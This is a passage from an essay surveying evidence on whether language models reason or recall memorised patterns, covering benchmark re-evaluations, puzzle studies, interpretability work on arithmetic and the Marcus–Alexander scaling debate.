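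Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the experiment with 20 of these models, all open-weight and with at most 27 billion parameters. Nineteen did worse on the variants. On average, scores fell by about five percentage points.

A drop of that size is hard to distinguish from noise in a single model, because there are only 100 original questions. On 100 questions, a model that gets about 60% right has a standard error of roughly five percentage points. The 5,000 variants do not solve the problem, because the 50 variants of each question share its structure and are not independent. Długosz and colleagues therefore used a statistical model that gives each question its own difficulty. They fitted it to 2,000 random resamples of the questions to see how often the drop would disappear.

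Eight of the 20 drops were significant at the usual 5% threshold. The re-evaluation also found that the variants contain larger numbers than the originals, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had said the range did not increase significantly. Larger numbers make the arithmetic harder without changing the reasoning required. The last column below shows the p-value of each of the eight drops after the re-evaluation adjusted for the larger numbers. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the variants made no difference.

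| Model | Originals (%) | Variants (%) | p-value | p-value allowing for larger numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| phi-2 | 60.0 | 39.7 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | 87.0 | 79.4 | 0.013 | 0.239 |
| gemma-2-9b | 69.0 | 61.1 | 0.024 | 0.013 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 | 36.0 | 27.5 | 0.025 | 0.207 |
| Meta-Llama-3-8B | 55.0 | 47.4 | 0.026 | 0.013 |
| gemma-2b | 19.0 | 12.0 | 0.030 | 0.081 |
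| Mathstral-7B-v0.1 | 82.0 | 75.1 | 0.042 | 0.046 |
| gemma-7b-it | 31.0 | 22.8 | 0.043 | 0.133 |

Phi-2, gemma-2-9b, Meta-Llama-3-8B and Mathstral still show significant drops. Testing 20 models also makes it more likely that at least one drop will appear significant by chance. When Długosz and colleagues corrected for this, only phi-2's drop remained significant, with or without the allowance for larger numbers.

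They then gave the eight models prompts with reworded examples, and others that asked for a short Python program instead of a written answer. For five of the eight, the drop was no longer significant under any of the four new prompts. With one of the Python prompts, phi-2 solved 63.0% of the originals and 66.6% of the variants. Python did the arithmetic, so phi-2 had probably struggled with the variants' calculations rather than with working out which steps to take.

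A drop can also disappear because the model does worse on the original problems. Under one reworded prompt, Phi-3.5-mini did equally well on both sets, but its score on the originals had fallen from 87% to 73%. This is consistent with the model having seen the original questions in training and recalling them best when the prompt had its familiar form.

The re-evaluation shows that Mirzadeh and colleagues had too little evidence for a general claim about all these models. But a drop that is not significant may still be real. Chance alone would make about one of the 20 tests significant, and eight were. Nineteen of the 20 models also did worse on the variants. That would be very unlikely if the variants made no difference, though less unlikely than it looks because all the models answered the same questions and many are closely related. A single test of all 20 models together would have been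 more sensitive than 20 separate ones.

Repeating the measurements also gave quite different numbers. Mirzadeh and colleagues reported a drop of 24.4 points for gemma-7b, while Długosz and colleagues found a drop of 0.3. The latter suspect that the published models have since changed, or that small differences in the prompts explain the gap. They did not retest the OpenAI models, newer systems, or the harder variants in which Mirzadeh and colleagues added irrelevant clauses.

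The high scores on the variants matter more to the question of general reasoning than the drops do. A model that had memorised whole answers would fail almost every variant, but the best of the 20 models got 88.2% right, which practically rules out recall of whole answers. It hardly counts against recall of solution patterns, because a model that remembers how to solve a problem about sharing chocolates can put in new numbers. A model that reasons and one that recalls patterns would both probably score well and drop a little, so the likelihood ratio between the two explanations is close to 1.

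### Towers, boats and the limits of output

Several of the same Apple researchers then turned from word problems to puzzles. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) explain that existing mathematics tests could not separate better reasoning from prior exposure to the problems. Models had done worse on the 2025 edition of AIME, an American mathematics competition, than on the 2024 edition, even though people had done better. This suggests that the models had seen some of the older problems or similar ones.

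The researchers chose four puzzles whose size they could increase without changing the rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. The researchers gave each puzzle to reasoning models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, with 25 attempts per size. Claude and DeepSeek-R1 could write up to 64,000 tokens.

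Accuracy declined as the puzzles grew and then fell to nearly zero. Claude solved the five-disk tower almost every time, but its working contained almost no correct solutions for eight disks or more. The models also began to write less working as the puzzles approached the size at which accuracy collapsed, although most had plenty of tokens left. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had failed to develop a general ability to solve problems.

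*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) objected that the test measured how long a list of moves a model could write. A 15-disk Tower of Hanoi takes 32,767 moves, too many to list in 64,000 tokens. When the critics instead asked for a short program to print the moves, several models wrote one with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens.

The token limit explains the failures on the largest towers but not on the smaller ones. At about ten tokens per move, solutions for up to 12 disks fit within 64,000 tokens, but the failures began at eight disks, which require 255 moves.

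The growing chance of a slip is a better explanation, since one wrong move spoils the whole answer. A solver that gets each move right 99.9% of the time would complete 77% of eight-disk towers, 36% of ten-disk towers and fewer than 2% of twelve-disk towers. Most people would also make a mistake in the 255 moves of an eight-disk tower if they had no board to look at.

But a constant error rate per move doesn't fit Claude's results. A rate high enough to bring success with eight disks close to zero would also make about a third of the attempts with five disks fail. Claude also made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks but fewer than 50 with twelve, although the early moves should be no harder. Something other than the number of moves made the larger towers harder for Claude.

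Each side claims too much for its best experiment, since neither experiment does much to distinguish a model that reasons from one that recalls solutions. The Apple team found that writing the solution method into the prompt did not help, and took this as a sign that the models could not follow logical steps. But the method for the Tower of Hanoi is widely known, so the models probably knew it already, and being given it would not help a model whose only problem was careless execution. The critics took the models' working Tower of Hanoi programs as proof of "intact reasoning capabilities", but writing such a program is one of the most common exercises in programming courses, so a model that only recalls solutions could do it just as easily.

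The River Crossing puzzle had a more serious flaw, because some versions of it had no solution. In the puzzle, pairs of people have to cross a river under rules about who may be left with whom. Shojaee and colleagues used a boat for three whenever there were more than three pairs, and with that boat the puzzle is impossible for six or more pairs. Failures on those versions should be ignored, since a model would fail whether it was reasoning or recalling. Failures with three pairs do count, because that puzzle can be solved in 11 crossings, and Claude usually went wrong after about four.

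A model made 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi but only four in River Crossing. The Apple team suggests that examples of River Crossing are rarer on the web, which would be evidence that the model relies on recall. Critics point out that the next move in the Tower of Hanoi follows from a fixed rule, whereas other puzzles require a search among many possible moves. Either explanation would account for the difference. A rare puzzle that needed no search would help to tell them apart, such as a tower with an unfamiliar rule about which disks may lie on which.

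*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) repeated the two disputed puzzles. On the Tower of Hanoi, models still failed at around eight disks when the prompts asked for a few moves at a time, so the collapse was partly real and not caused only by the limit on output. On River Crossing, models succeeded with more than 100 pairs when the puzzles had solutions, so the earlier collapse was largely a product of impossible puzzles.

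One published failure looks more like recall. *BeyondBench* (2025) prints an attempt at the seven-disk Tower of Hanoi by Qwen3-4B, answering without extended working. The model broke the rules at move 23, continued with invalid moves, and stated at move 63 that all the disks had arrived. The seven-disk puzzle needs at least 127 moves, and the six-disk puzzle needs 63. A model that was reasoning but had lost track of the puzzle would stop at 63 only by coincidence, while one imitating a familiar solution might well stop there. But this is one attempt by a very small model.

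### False premises and hidden rules

*Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) asked two small models trained with reinforcement learning to reason from premises that contradicted what they had learned. The 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 74.8% to 41.2%, and the 3-billion-parameter model's from 64.2% to 36.0%. The paper concludes that models "consistently default to reciting memorized knowledge".

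The models still got about two in five of the altered problems right, so "consistently" is too strong. Each model kept a little over half of its original accuracy. A model that only recalled answers probably wouldn't score that high, unless guessing works unusually well on these problems, and the drop is probably too large for a model that only reasoned. Developers also train models to give true answers, so a model may sometimes correct a false premise when it should reason from it, and give the familiar answer even though it could work out the other one.

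*Rethinking RL Evaluation* gave its models the new rule, as Wu and colleagues had done. Nostalgebraist wanted models to infer the rule from examples, and *Failing to Falsify* (2026), a test of reasoning models, comes closer to this. It uses a task that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1960. The solver learns that three numbers, such as 2, 4 and 6, fit a hidden rule, proposes other triples to see whether they fit, and then states the rule. Most of Wason's participants first announced a wrong rule, typically because they had tried only triples that fitted their own guess.

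The percentages below show how often two reasoning models found the rule. In the dual-goal version, the solver looks for two complementary rules instead of one, which encourages it to test triples that its first guess excludes.

| Kind of rule | DeepSeek-R1-Llama-70B | With dual goal | Gemini 2.5 Pro | With dual goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order of the numbers | 16.0 | 36.0 | 60.0 | 60.0 |
| Odd and even | 13.3 | 33.3 | 86.7 | 53.3 |
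| Positive and negative | 6.7 | 60.0 | 40.0 | 93.3 |
| Other number properties | 64.0 | 52.0 | 92.0 | 88.0 |

Wason's original rule, that the numbers increase, is about order. A model relying on memory of the famous experiment should do best on rules about order. Neither model did, and Gemini got 92% on rules about other number properties against 60% on order, so it probably was not repeating the textbook answer. But all four kinds of rule use familiar ideas about numbers, so Gemini could have run through a list of common properties without being able to infer an unfamiliar rule.

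The failures are weaker evidence. They count only slightly in favour of recall, because a reasoner with human habits would quite probably fail often in the plain version too. The dual goal raised Gemini's success on positive and negative numbers from 40% to 93%, so Gemini could find those rules but had been searching badly, as people do. The same change lowered its success on odd and even numbers from 87% to 53%. The percentages are consistent with as few as 15 attempts for some kinds of rule, so these changes may be partly chance.

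People make a related mistake with pictures. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) describes an experiment in which people saw three examples of a coloured grid before and after a change, then had to apply the same change to a new grid. One rule was to turn every shape blue except the least common one, which turns red. The researchers wrote the rule behind each answer as a small program and ran it on the examples the person had seen. Some people's wrong answers came from rules that fit only some of the examples.

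Someone who does this has inferred a rule and failed to check it, but a test that marks only the final grid would give them the same score as someone who guessed. Testers could examine models' errors in the same way. A wrong answer in base 9 might be the ordinary decimal sum, which a model relying on recall would produce, or it might come from a missed carry, which is the kind of mistake a model makes when reasoning. Counting each kind of error would help distinguish recall from reasoning even when the scores are identical.

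## Evidence from inside the models

Counting errors still judges a model by its answers, and two models can give the same answers while working in different ways. De Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) point out in *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* that any behaviour is compatible with infinitely many internal mechanisms. Tests also can't include every variation of a problem, so a model that passes one version may fail an equivalent one that wasn't tested.

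Researchers with access to a model's parameters can record its activations, the numbers it computes while processing a prompt. They can also change some of those numbers and see whether the answer changes. This is the stronger test, because a recorded pattern may be a by-product that doesn't affect the answer.

### The compressed-memorisation conjecture

In a 2021 reply to janus's results on sorted lists, nost proposed an account of what such a search would find, and called it speculative. On this account, a model learns regularities such as grammar as real rules early in training. These rules let it store passages of text in much less space, and a lot of its later training goes into storing passages this way. When the model receives a prompt, it blends the continuations of a huge number of stored passages that resemble the prompt. The superficial features of those passages differ and cancel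 out, while the deeper patterns they share add up. The result can look as if it came from an abstract rule that the model does not have.

Storing a text this way doesn't require understanding it. nost could not follow Grothendieck's treatise on algebraic geometry, but an ordinary file-compression program would still shrink it. A model could store a great deal of reasoning before it could reason, so it would seem better at abstraction than it was. nost therefore took unreliability as a sign of recall, since only what belongs to the compression scheme, such as grammar, would work dependably.

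nost also thought that transformers are poorly suited to search and recursion, which makes memorising examples of abstraction cheaper than learning to do it. Models would eventually have to learn the real thing or stop improving. But they had so much left to memorise that this weakness could stay hidden for a long time. Rising scores therefore can't refute the conjecture, at least not soon, which is a good reason to look inside.

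janus had already given the opposing view in the comment that nost was answering. Language models learn style before substance, so they can imitate a famous author before they can keep track of where objects are. People learn in roughly the opposite order, and may wrongly conclude that a model which starts with surface patterns will never get beyond them. GPT-2 was bad at keeping track of objects, but GPT-3 had little trouble with it. janus thought that models reach the same deep patterns as people by a different route.

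Researchers who trace how a model produces an answer should find a blend of stored examples if nost is right and, at least for skills the model has mastered, a working procedure if janus is right.

### A small network that learned an exact procedure

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) found such a procedure in a tiny one-layer transformer trained only on addition modulo 113. In this arithmetic, numbers start again from 0 after 112, so 55 + 71 makes 13. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. It soon got all of these right but failed on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training sums, it began to get nearly all the unseen ones right too. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

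The network had learned to add by rotation. It turns a number a into the angle wa, where w is a multiple of 2π/113, and then works in three steps:

1. It looks up the sine and cosine of wa and wb.
2. It combines them using the identity cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb), and a similar one for the sine.
3. For each possible answer c, it computes cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct.

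With a single frequency w, the closest wrong answer would score 0.998, which is hard to tell from the correct answer's score of 1. The network adds up the scores for five frequencies, and a wrong answer that scores close to 1 on one of them scores lower on others. When Nanda and colleagues removed these five frequencies, accuracy fell to chance. Removing all the other frequencies slightly improved the network's performance.

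Before the sudden improvement, the network memorised its training sums, then gradually developed the general procedure while its score on unseen sums stayed low. The score jumped only when weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, removed the memorised sums. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of this field, describes a later explanation in which memorising and general solutions compete, and weight decay favours the more efficient one. This is close to what Gwern guessed about addition in 2020.

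*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), a philosophical paper, calls this a transition from rote memorisation to principled understanding. The experiment does show that a transformer can learn an exact rule. But this network had only one task, and it saw nearly a third of all possible cases thousands of times. nost's claim was about what is easiest for a network to learn when it has to predict all kinds of text, and this experiment hardly tests that.

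### Heuristics in language models

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied how four language models, including Llama 3 8B, do arithmetic. They gave the models prompts such as "226 − 68 =" and replaced the activations of one component at a time with those from a different arithmetic problem to see which components affected the answer.

When Llama 3 8B solves an arithmetic problem, a few components copy the two numbers and the operator to the end of the prompt. Neurons in the second half of the network then produce the answer. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5% of each layer, were enough to get the answers right. Most of these neurons respond to a simple pattern. For example, one responds when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180.

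Several imprecise patterns can together single out one number. There are 31 whole numbers from 150 to 180. If other neurons boost results that end in 8, only 158, 168 and 178 fit both patterns. If still others boost results that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3, only 158, the right answer, fits all three. The real neurons each raise the scores of the answers that fit their pattern, rather than eliminating candidates one after another. The model then gives the answer with the highest total.

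Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics" and conclude that the models use neither a robust algorithm nor memorised sums. Switching off the neurons for one pattern reduced accuracy more on sums that fitted the pattern than on others. They also examined versions of another model, Pythia-6.9B, saved during its training. The heuristics built up gradually, with no sign that an exact procedure was replacing them.

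nost was right that many weak contributions add up to an answer. But these neurons store patterns in numbers, which are much more general than passages of text. The neuron for results between 150 and 180 covers thousands of subtractions, many of which the model probably never saw in training. The finding may also depend on how these models read numbers. Llama 3 treats every number up to 1,000 as a single token, while column arithmetic needs separate digits, so a model that reads one digit at a time might learn something closer to the school method.

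### One sum by two paths

Anthropic's researchers traced a sum through a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, describe its activity in terms of features, patterns of activation that often correspond to a recognisable concept. For 36 + 59, the model works along two paths at once:

- One path estimates the size of the answer. Features for "near 36" and "near 60" lead to one for a sum near 92.
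- The other path finds the last digit. Features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 lead to an entry in a memorised table, which gives a sum ending in 5.

The model needs both paths to get the answer. Of the numbers ending in 5, 95 is the closest to the estimate (3 away, while 85 is 7 away), so the model answers 95. It never carries a 1, because the tens come from the estimate. This method gives the right answer as long as the estimate is off by less than 5.

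With a table of 100 one-digit sums and a rough estimate of the total, a model could therefore do all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. The method gets much harder as numbers grow, because the estimate must still be off by less than 5. That requires a precision of about 5% for a sum near 100, but 0.005% for a sum near 100,000, unless the model has further paths for the middle digits. If GPT-3 added in a similar way, this would help to explain why its accuracy fell so much faster with the number of digits than it would have with column addition.

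When the researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it described the school method, including carrying the 1. It had learned to explain addition from human explanations, separately from learning to add. A model's explanation of how it reached an answer is therefore weak evidence of how it actually did so, which matters for tests such as Arkoudas's that rely partly on reading explanations.

The model also used the table entry for 6 and 9 in text with no plus sign. One text cited volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, and the model had to predict the year. Volume 36 came out in 1995, 36 years after 1959, and the feature for adding 6 and 9 was active. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced it with the feature for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. If the model had remembered the citation, that change should have had little effect. The result counts against the conjecture, at least for this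 skill, because the model used one mechanism in very different contexts.

The researchers found a similar mixture outside arithmetic. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activated features for Texas and then answered Austin. When the researchers replaced those with features for California, it answered Sacramento. The model also used a direct association between Dallas and Austin, so it was reasoning in two steps and taking a shortcut at the same time.

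Other researchers describe the same division of labour differently. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* reports that some parts of a model approximate the size of the answer while others compute properties such as whether it is even. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that three mid-sized models place numbers on a spiral and add them by rotation, much as the tiny network did. These accounts may be partly compatible, since a neuron that responds to every result ending in 5 could be one of a set of crude heuristics or part of a rotation.

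### Tracing answers to training documents

Another approach is to identify the training documents an answer depends on. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) studied two models from the company Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. Each model answered 40 factual questions and 40 mathematical ones, such as finding the slope of a line between two points. The researchers then estimated how much each of 5 million training documents had raised or lowered the probability of each answer.

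They then searched the 500 most influential documents for the answer itself. For the smaller model, they found it for 55% of the factual questions but only 7.4% of the mathematical ones. For the larger model, the figures were 30% and zero. The sample did contain documents with steps of the mathematical answers, but they had little influence. The influential documents often showed how to do the calculation. Formulas or code for computing a slope ranked in the top 100 for 16 of the 20 slope questions in the smaller model and for all 20 in the larger one.

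The 5 million documents were a small sample of the training text, so Ruis and colleagues may have missed rare documents that contained the answers. They think this is unlikely, partly because the influential documents they found were so relevant. The same documents also tended to influence the model's answers to every question of one type, whatever numbers the question used.

This is strong evidence against the idea that models retrieve whole answers. It is much weaker evidence against nost's conjecture that a model blends a very large number of similar passages, because such a model would also depend little on any one document and would be influenced most by passages that work through the same kind of problem. Documents that helped with one type of problem also mostly didn't help with the others. The models had learned particular procedures from text, which is narrower than a general ability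 to reason.

### The same sum in digits and in words

de Varda and colleagues tested 13 base models on 2,000 additions and subtractions, written either in digits or in words. The median model got 87.4% right in digits, 36.4% in English words, 17.9% in Spanish and 6.8% in Italian. Someone who can add 44 and 22 can add forty-four and twenty-two, so this is just the kind of unreliability that nost took as a sign of blended memories.

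Measurements inside the models suggest another cause. De Varda and colleagues identified the 1% of neurons that mattered most for sums in digits, and measured how much each model relied on them for sums in words. A model almost always got the answer wrong when it hardly used these neurons, and got it right more often, though still not reliably, when it used them more. The models seem to have a mechanism for arithmetic that they often fail to use when sums are written in words, and janus had explained GPT-3's uneven sorting in the same way. If the models were blending memories, we would expect more of their correct answers to sums in words to come from separate memories of such sums. But the researchers do not know what procedure the shared neurons carry out, and a simple measure of the model's uncertainty predicted its errors at least as well as its use of these neurons did.

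Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, went further and tried to repair failures. They found neurons that three Llama models used for bare sums, word problems and Python code. When the largest model solved a problem in one format but failed it in another, the researchers copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected over 97% of the failed additions and subtractions. Copying the activations of randomly chosen neurons corrected almost none.

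They conclude that the failures came from the wrong activity in a shared mechanism. That may be right, but copying may also have worked because it supplied the failed run with a finished answer. The neurons came from late layers, where the answer is already present, and for addition nearly four in five of the labels that Naganna and colleagues gave them concern the result. The repair shows that the formats share the machinery for producing an answer, but not that they share the machinery for working it out.

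### Whether heuristics count as reasoning

Column addition also relies on a memorised table of one-digit sums. Claude uses much the same table but estimates instead of carrying, so dismissing its method for being partly memorised would mean dismissing column addition too.

People don't use a single algorithm for arithmetic either. The *Rune article companion*, a web page about arithmetic in transformers, points out that we remember 7 × 8, divide 963 by 17 on paper and estimate tips with shortcuts. Someone doing 36 + 59 in their head may add 60 and subtract 1. If a scan of that person's brain showed only a collection of tricks, we would not conclude that they cannot reason.

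But most adults can also write the sum down, use a method that works for numbers of any length, and adapt it when the rules change. For example, 6 + 8 ends in 4 in base 10 but in 5 in base 9. A model with a fixed table of decimal endings would get the base-9 digit wrong, which fits the fall in models' scores when Wu and colleagues changed the base. A person has the same decimal table in memory but can apply a further rule to correct the answer.

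The mechanisms found so far are therefore close to what Nostalgebraist called learned arithmetic. They provide strong evidence that models compute sums they have never seen, but little evidence about rule inference, because none of these studies traced a model as it worked out an invented system from examples.

Arithmetic may also be an unusual case. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to remove the parts of a model's weights that mostly serve memorised text. The edited models got worse at arithmetic and at recalling facts, but kept their general logical reasoning and could still find facts in a passage they were given. If arithmetic depends unusually heavily on narrow, memorised structures, the heuristics behind it are a poor guide to how models handle a logical argument.

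### How much of a model these methods explain

Lindsey and colleagues found a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are the successes. They say that even these explanations capture a small fraction of what the model was doing. They traced the steps in a simplified substitute for Claude, which had 30 million features, and took the movement of information between tokens as given. They then checked the main steps by intervening in Claude itself.

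The other studies explain more of what the model does, but on a much smaller task. The components that Nikankin and colleagues identified account for 96% of Llama 3 8B's performance on arithmetic, but only on short problems that the model had already got right. de Varda and colleagues studied models with at most 32 billion parameters, which had to answer without writing out their working.

As with prompting, a success is better evidence here than a failure. The 6-and-9 feature shows that a language model can reuse one piece of arithmetic in very different contexts. But for the other three-quarters of the prompts, nobody knows whether Claude followed a procedure too complicated for the method to reveal or blended memories as nost described.

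## Scaling curves, predictions and how they turned out

Nobody can yet trace most of what a large model does, but we can compare models of different sizes without looking inside them. The GPT-3 paper plotted dozens of scores against the number of parameters, and readers used the curves to predict what larger models would do. Enough time has passed to check many of those predictions.

### Two readings of the same plots

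Nostalgebraist sorted the few-shot curves into three groups. On some tasks, including a test of physical common sense and at least five of six reading tests, the curve had mostly levelled off by 175 billion parameters, still below fine-tuned models. On others, the scores were so erratic that a larger model might bring big gains or none. Only a few tasks, such as translation, showed clear room for larger models to improve.

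dxu listed eight tasks on which smaller models had made little or no steady progress before scores rose sharply. Four of them were also among Nostalgebraist's examples of flat or noisy curves. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, dxu saw a flat line from 2.6 to 13 billion parameters and then a jump at 175 billion. Nostalgebraist at first thought this a fair point, but went back to the graphs and decided that the jumps looked like noise.

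The size of the tests settles part of the argument. CommitmentBank, another of the disputed tasks, has fewer than 60 questions in its development set, so a score near 50% has a standard error of almost seven points, and an apparent jump could easily be chance. BoolQ has more than 3,000 questions, which brings the standard error below one point, so a jump large enough to see on a graph probably isn't due to which questions were in the set. The prompt may still explain part of it. The evidence for the jump also comes from a single model, which isn't enough to tell whether the score leapt or had started to climb steadily.

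Flat curves are also hard to interpret. Nostalgebraist's examples of lasting gaps included a word-meaning test, but GPT-3 later did much better on it with a new prompt. The flat curve had therefore reflected OpenAI's prompt as well as the model's ability.

dxu also saw a contradiction. Nostalgebraist found it unsurprising that better text predictors got better scores, yet doubted that few-shot scores would catch up with those of fine-tuned models. Nostalgebraist answered that even small models understood a lot of language, if noisily, and that fine-tuning brought this out much better than examples in a prompt did. The comparison was with a dog owner who is sure that dogs feel empathy but thinks little of a paper claiming to prove it. The two views are compatible. They are also mainly about understanding language, and of dxu's eight tasks only arithmetic and unscrambling words come close to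 testing whether a model can infer rules.

### Small gains per step and sudden jumps

In the 2021 discussion of nost's essay, janus gave a reason to expect jumps even from a model that improves smoothly. Many tasks take a long series of steps, and one bad step ruins the result. If each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of completing n steps is pⁿ.

| Accuracy per step | Chance of completing 100 steps | Steps completed half the time |
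|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.003% | 7 |
| 99% | 37% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 693 |

On a task with many steps, raising accuracy per step from 90% to 99% turns a system that almost always fails into one that succeeds more than a third of the time. janus and collaborators had seen something like this in experiments, where larger models were much better at maths problems worked in several steps, but their single-step accuracy rose more gradually.

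nost had not considered the argument before and accepted that it must apply to any multi-step task at some point. But writing a page of text also takes hundreds of steps, and the quality of generated text improves smoothly. nost suggested two reasons. An odd word is not always fatal, and even small models get nearly every word acceptably right, so they are already past the range in which the effect is large. nost also thought the argument might explain GPT-3's arithmetic, if the network carries out a calculation in successive layers and can slip at each one.

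The arithmetic scores fit that suggestion only if addition takes many hidden steps. If three-digit addition took one step per column, accuracy per step would have had to rise from 44% in the 13-billion-parameter model to 93% in the full GPT-3 to produce their scores, which is still a jump. With 20 steps, it would have had to rise only from 88% to 99%.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that many sudden jumps in ability come from how researchers score the answers. An exact-match score gives no credit for a sum unless every digit is right. When nearly right answers earned partial credit, the scores of GPT-3 models improved smoothly with size. More than 92% of the sudden gains reported on BIG-Bench appeared under two scoring methods, neither of which gives partial credit.

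Scoring with partial credit makes progress easier to forecast, which weakens dxu's remark that nobody could have predicted the curves. The jumps are still real for someone who needs the right answer, since even one wrong digit makes a sum wrong.

The shape of a curve is also weak evidence about reasoning. nost took gradual gains as a sign that scale mostly removes noise, and dxu took sudden ones as a sign that GPT-3 could generalise. But the small network that Nanda and colleagues studied gradually learned an exact rule while its score on unseen sums stayed low. And a model that relied on patchy recall could go suddenly from failing to passing if scored by exact match.

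### Marcus on GPT-2, and the old prompts again

In January 2020, four months before the GPT-3 paper, Gary Marcus published *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence*. He had given GPT-2 simple sentences to complete. For four plates with one cookie on each, it put the total at 24. For someone who grew up in Hamburg, it gave English as the fluent language. Marcus treated GPT-2 as a test of John Locke's view that the mind starts as a blank slate and learns everything from experience. The system had no built-in knowledge of language but every advantage in data and computing power, and Marcus still judged what it learned to be superficial and unreliable. He concluded that it was time to consider investing in different approaches.

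In June 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander described a cycle in *My Bet*. Someone releases an impressive system, and a critic, usually Marcus, finds trivial tasks it fails and argues that these need true intelligence. A bigger pattern-matcher then succeeds at them, and the critic moves on to slightly harder tasks.

Alexander reran some of the old prompts on the latest version of GPT-3. It got between five and seven right out of nine that GPT-2 had failed, depending on how strictly one marks. He gave it four and a half out of six on prompts that the original GPT-3 had failed in 2020. For a prompt about a table too wide for a doorway, its answer was to take the legs off the table, while the old version's had been to saw a door in half. He also tried a similar example of each prompt to check that OpenAI had not just added the right answers by hand.

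Marcus replied within days in *What does it mean when an AI fails?*. He agreed that models had become more likely to answer any given question correctly, at least between GPT-2 and GPT-3, but saw "zero qualitative change". In his view, larger models had seen more word sequences but still had no model of the world, so anyone could make them fail with new examples.

He and Davis then ran 80 of their 2020 prompts through the 2022 version of GPT-3. *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3* reports 40 successes (50%, up from 45% in 2020), 32 failures and 8 flawed replies. The errors were subtler and bizarre tangents were much rarer, but some answers had got worse. When six frogs sit on a log, two leave and three join, the 2020 version correctly counted seven frogs and the 2022 version counted five. Another prompt described a photograph of several painters, one of whom had died ten years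 before another was born. GPT-3 calculated the earliest year the photograph could have been taken but did not point out that no such photograph could exist.

Davis and Marcus also pointed out that Alexander had tested only prompts the older model had failed, so he could detect improvement but not decline. This matters a lot with only six prompts. If the newer model had been no better than the older one, and both had a 45% chance of success on every prompt, the newer model would still have succeeded on four or more of the six about a quarter of the time. The true chance is lower, because the old failures probably include the harder prompts, but the six results are weak evidence of progress by themselves.

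Their own comparison is not much stronger. The five-point difference has a standard error of about seven points, so the results are compatible with anything from a small decline to a gain of more than 15 points. The 2022 run also used only a fairly high temperature of 0.7, whereas about half of the 2020 replies were generated at temperature 0, where GPT-3 seems to have done better. A comparison at the same temperatures would probably have shown more improvement.

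It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from size. Alexander described the newer model as bigger, but OpenAI had also trained it further to follow instructions. The reruns are therefore weak evidence on whether scaling up text prediction alone would have been enough.

### What the failures were evidence of

In a second essay that month, *Somewhat Contra Marcus on AI Scaling*, Alexander argued that the failures were not evidence of a limit. GPT-2 had about a billion parameters, GPT-3 had about 100 billion, and the human brain has 100 trillion, by an estimate he called irresponsible. GPT-2, 100,000 times smaller than the brain, reasoned badly, and GPT-3, 1,000 times smaller, reasoned noticeably better. He asked why, if GPT-2 solved 20% of all reasoning problems and GPT-3 solved 40%, some later version should not reach 100%.

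In *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, Marcus objected that he had never claimed to have proof. He argued that developers had tried scaling seriously, with a larger budget than nearly any project in history, and that its failures were "evidence (not proof)" that they should look at alternatives.

GPT-2's failures would have been strong evidence against scaling if GPT-2 had been close to the largest model anyone could build, but OpenAI announced a model 117 times larger within months. People who expected scaling to work eventually and people who expected it to stall would both have predicted that a model as small as GPT-2 would make silly mistakes. Alexander was therefore right that those mistakes were weak evidence, with a likelihood ratio close to 1.

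His extrapolation could also fail, because scores that rise from 20% to 40% may level off at 60%. He acknowledged this, and put the odds that world-modelling develops out of ordinary pattern-matching as a network grows at close to 50–50.

Part of his case was that people make similar mistakes. He put the same questions to a five-year-old, who got 73% right, while GPT-3 got 63%. These percentages fit scores out of 15, the number of prompts he had rerun, so the difference would be one and a half questions in a test of one child. He also cited interviews by the psychologist Alexander Luria with Uzbek peasants. Luria told one man that all bears are white where there is always snow, and that there is always snow in Novaya Zemlya, then asked what colour the bears there are. The man replied that he had seen only black bears and did not talk about what he had not seen.

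Marcus thought this attacked a weak version of his position, since nobody wants an artificial intelligence that copies human errors. That is a fair answer if the aim is to build a reliable machine. But the child and the peasant are relevant to whether a system can reason at all, because an error that a reasoner would also make is poor evidence that the system can't reason.

Marcus had offered to bet that he and Davis would find many reasoning failures within a day of getting GPT-4. Alexander refused because he expected the same thing. A prediction that both sides share can't show which of them is right, however it turns out. Alexander offered five forecasts of his own:

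- 97% that by 2030 a language model based on deep learning would be significantly better than those of 2022, by Marcus's own admission;
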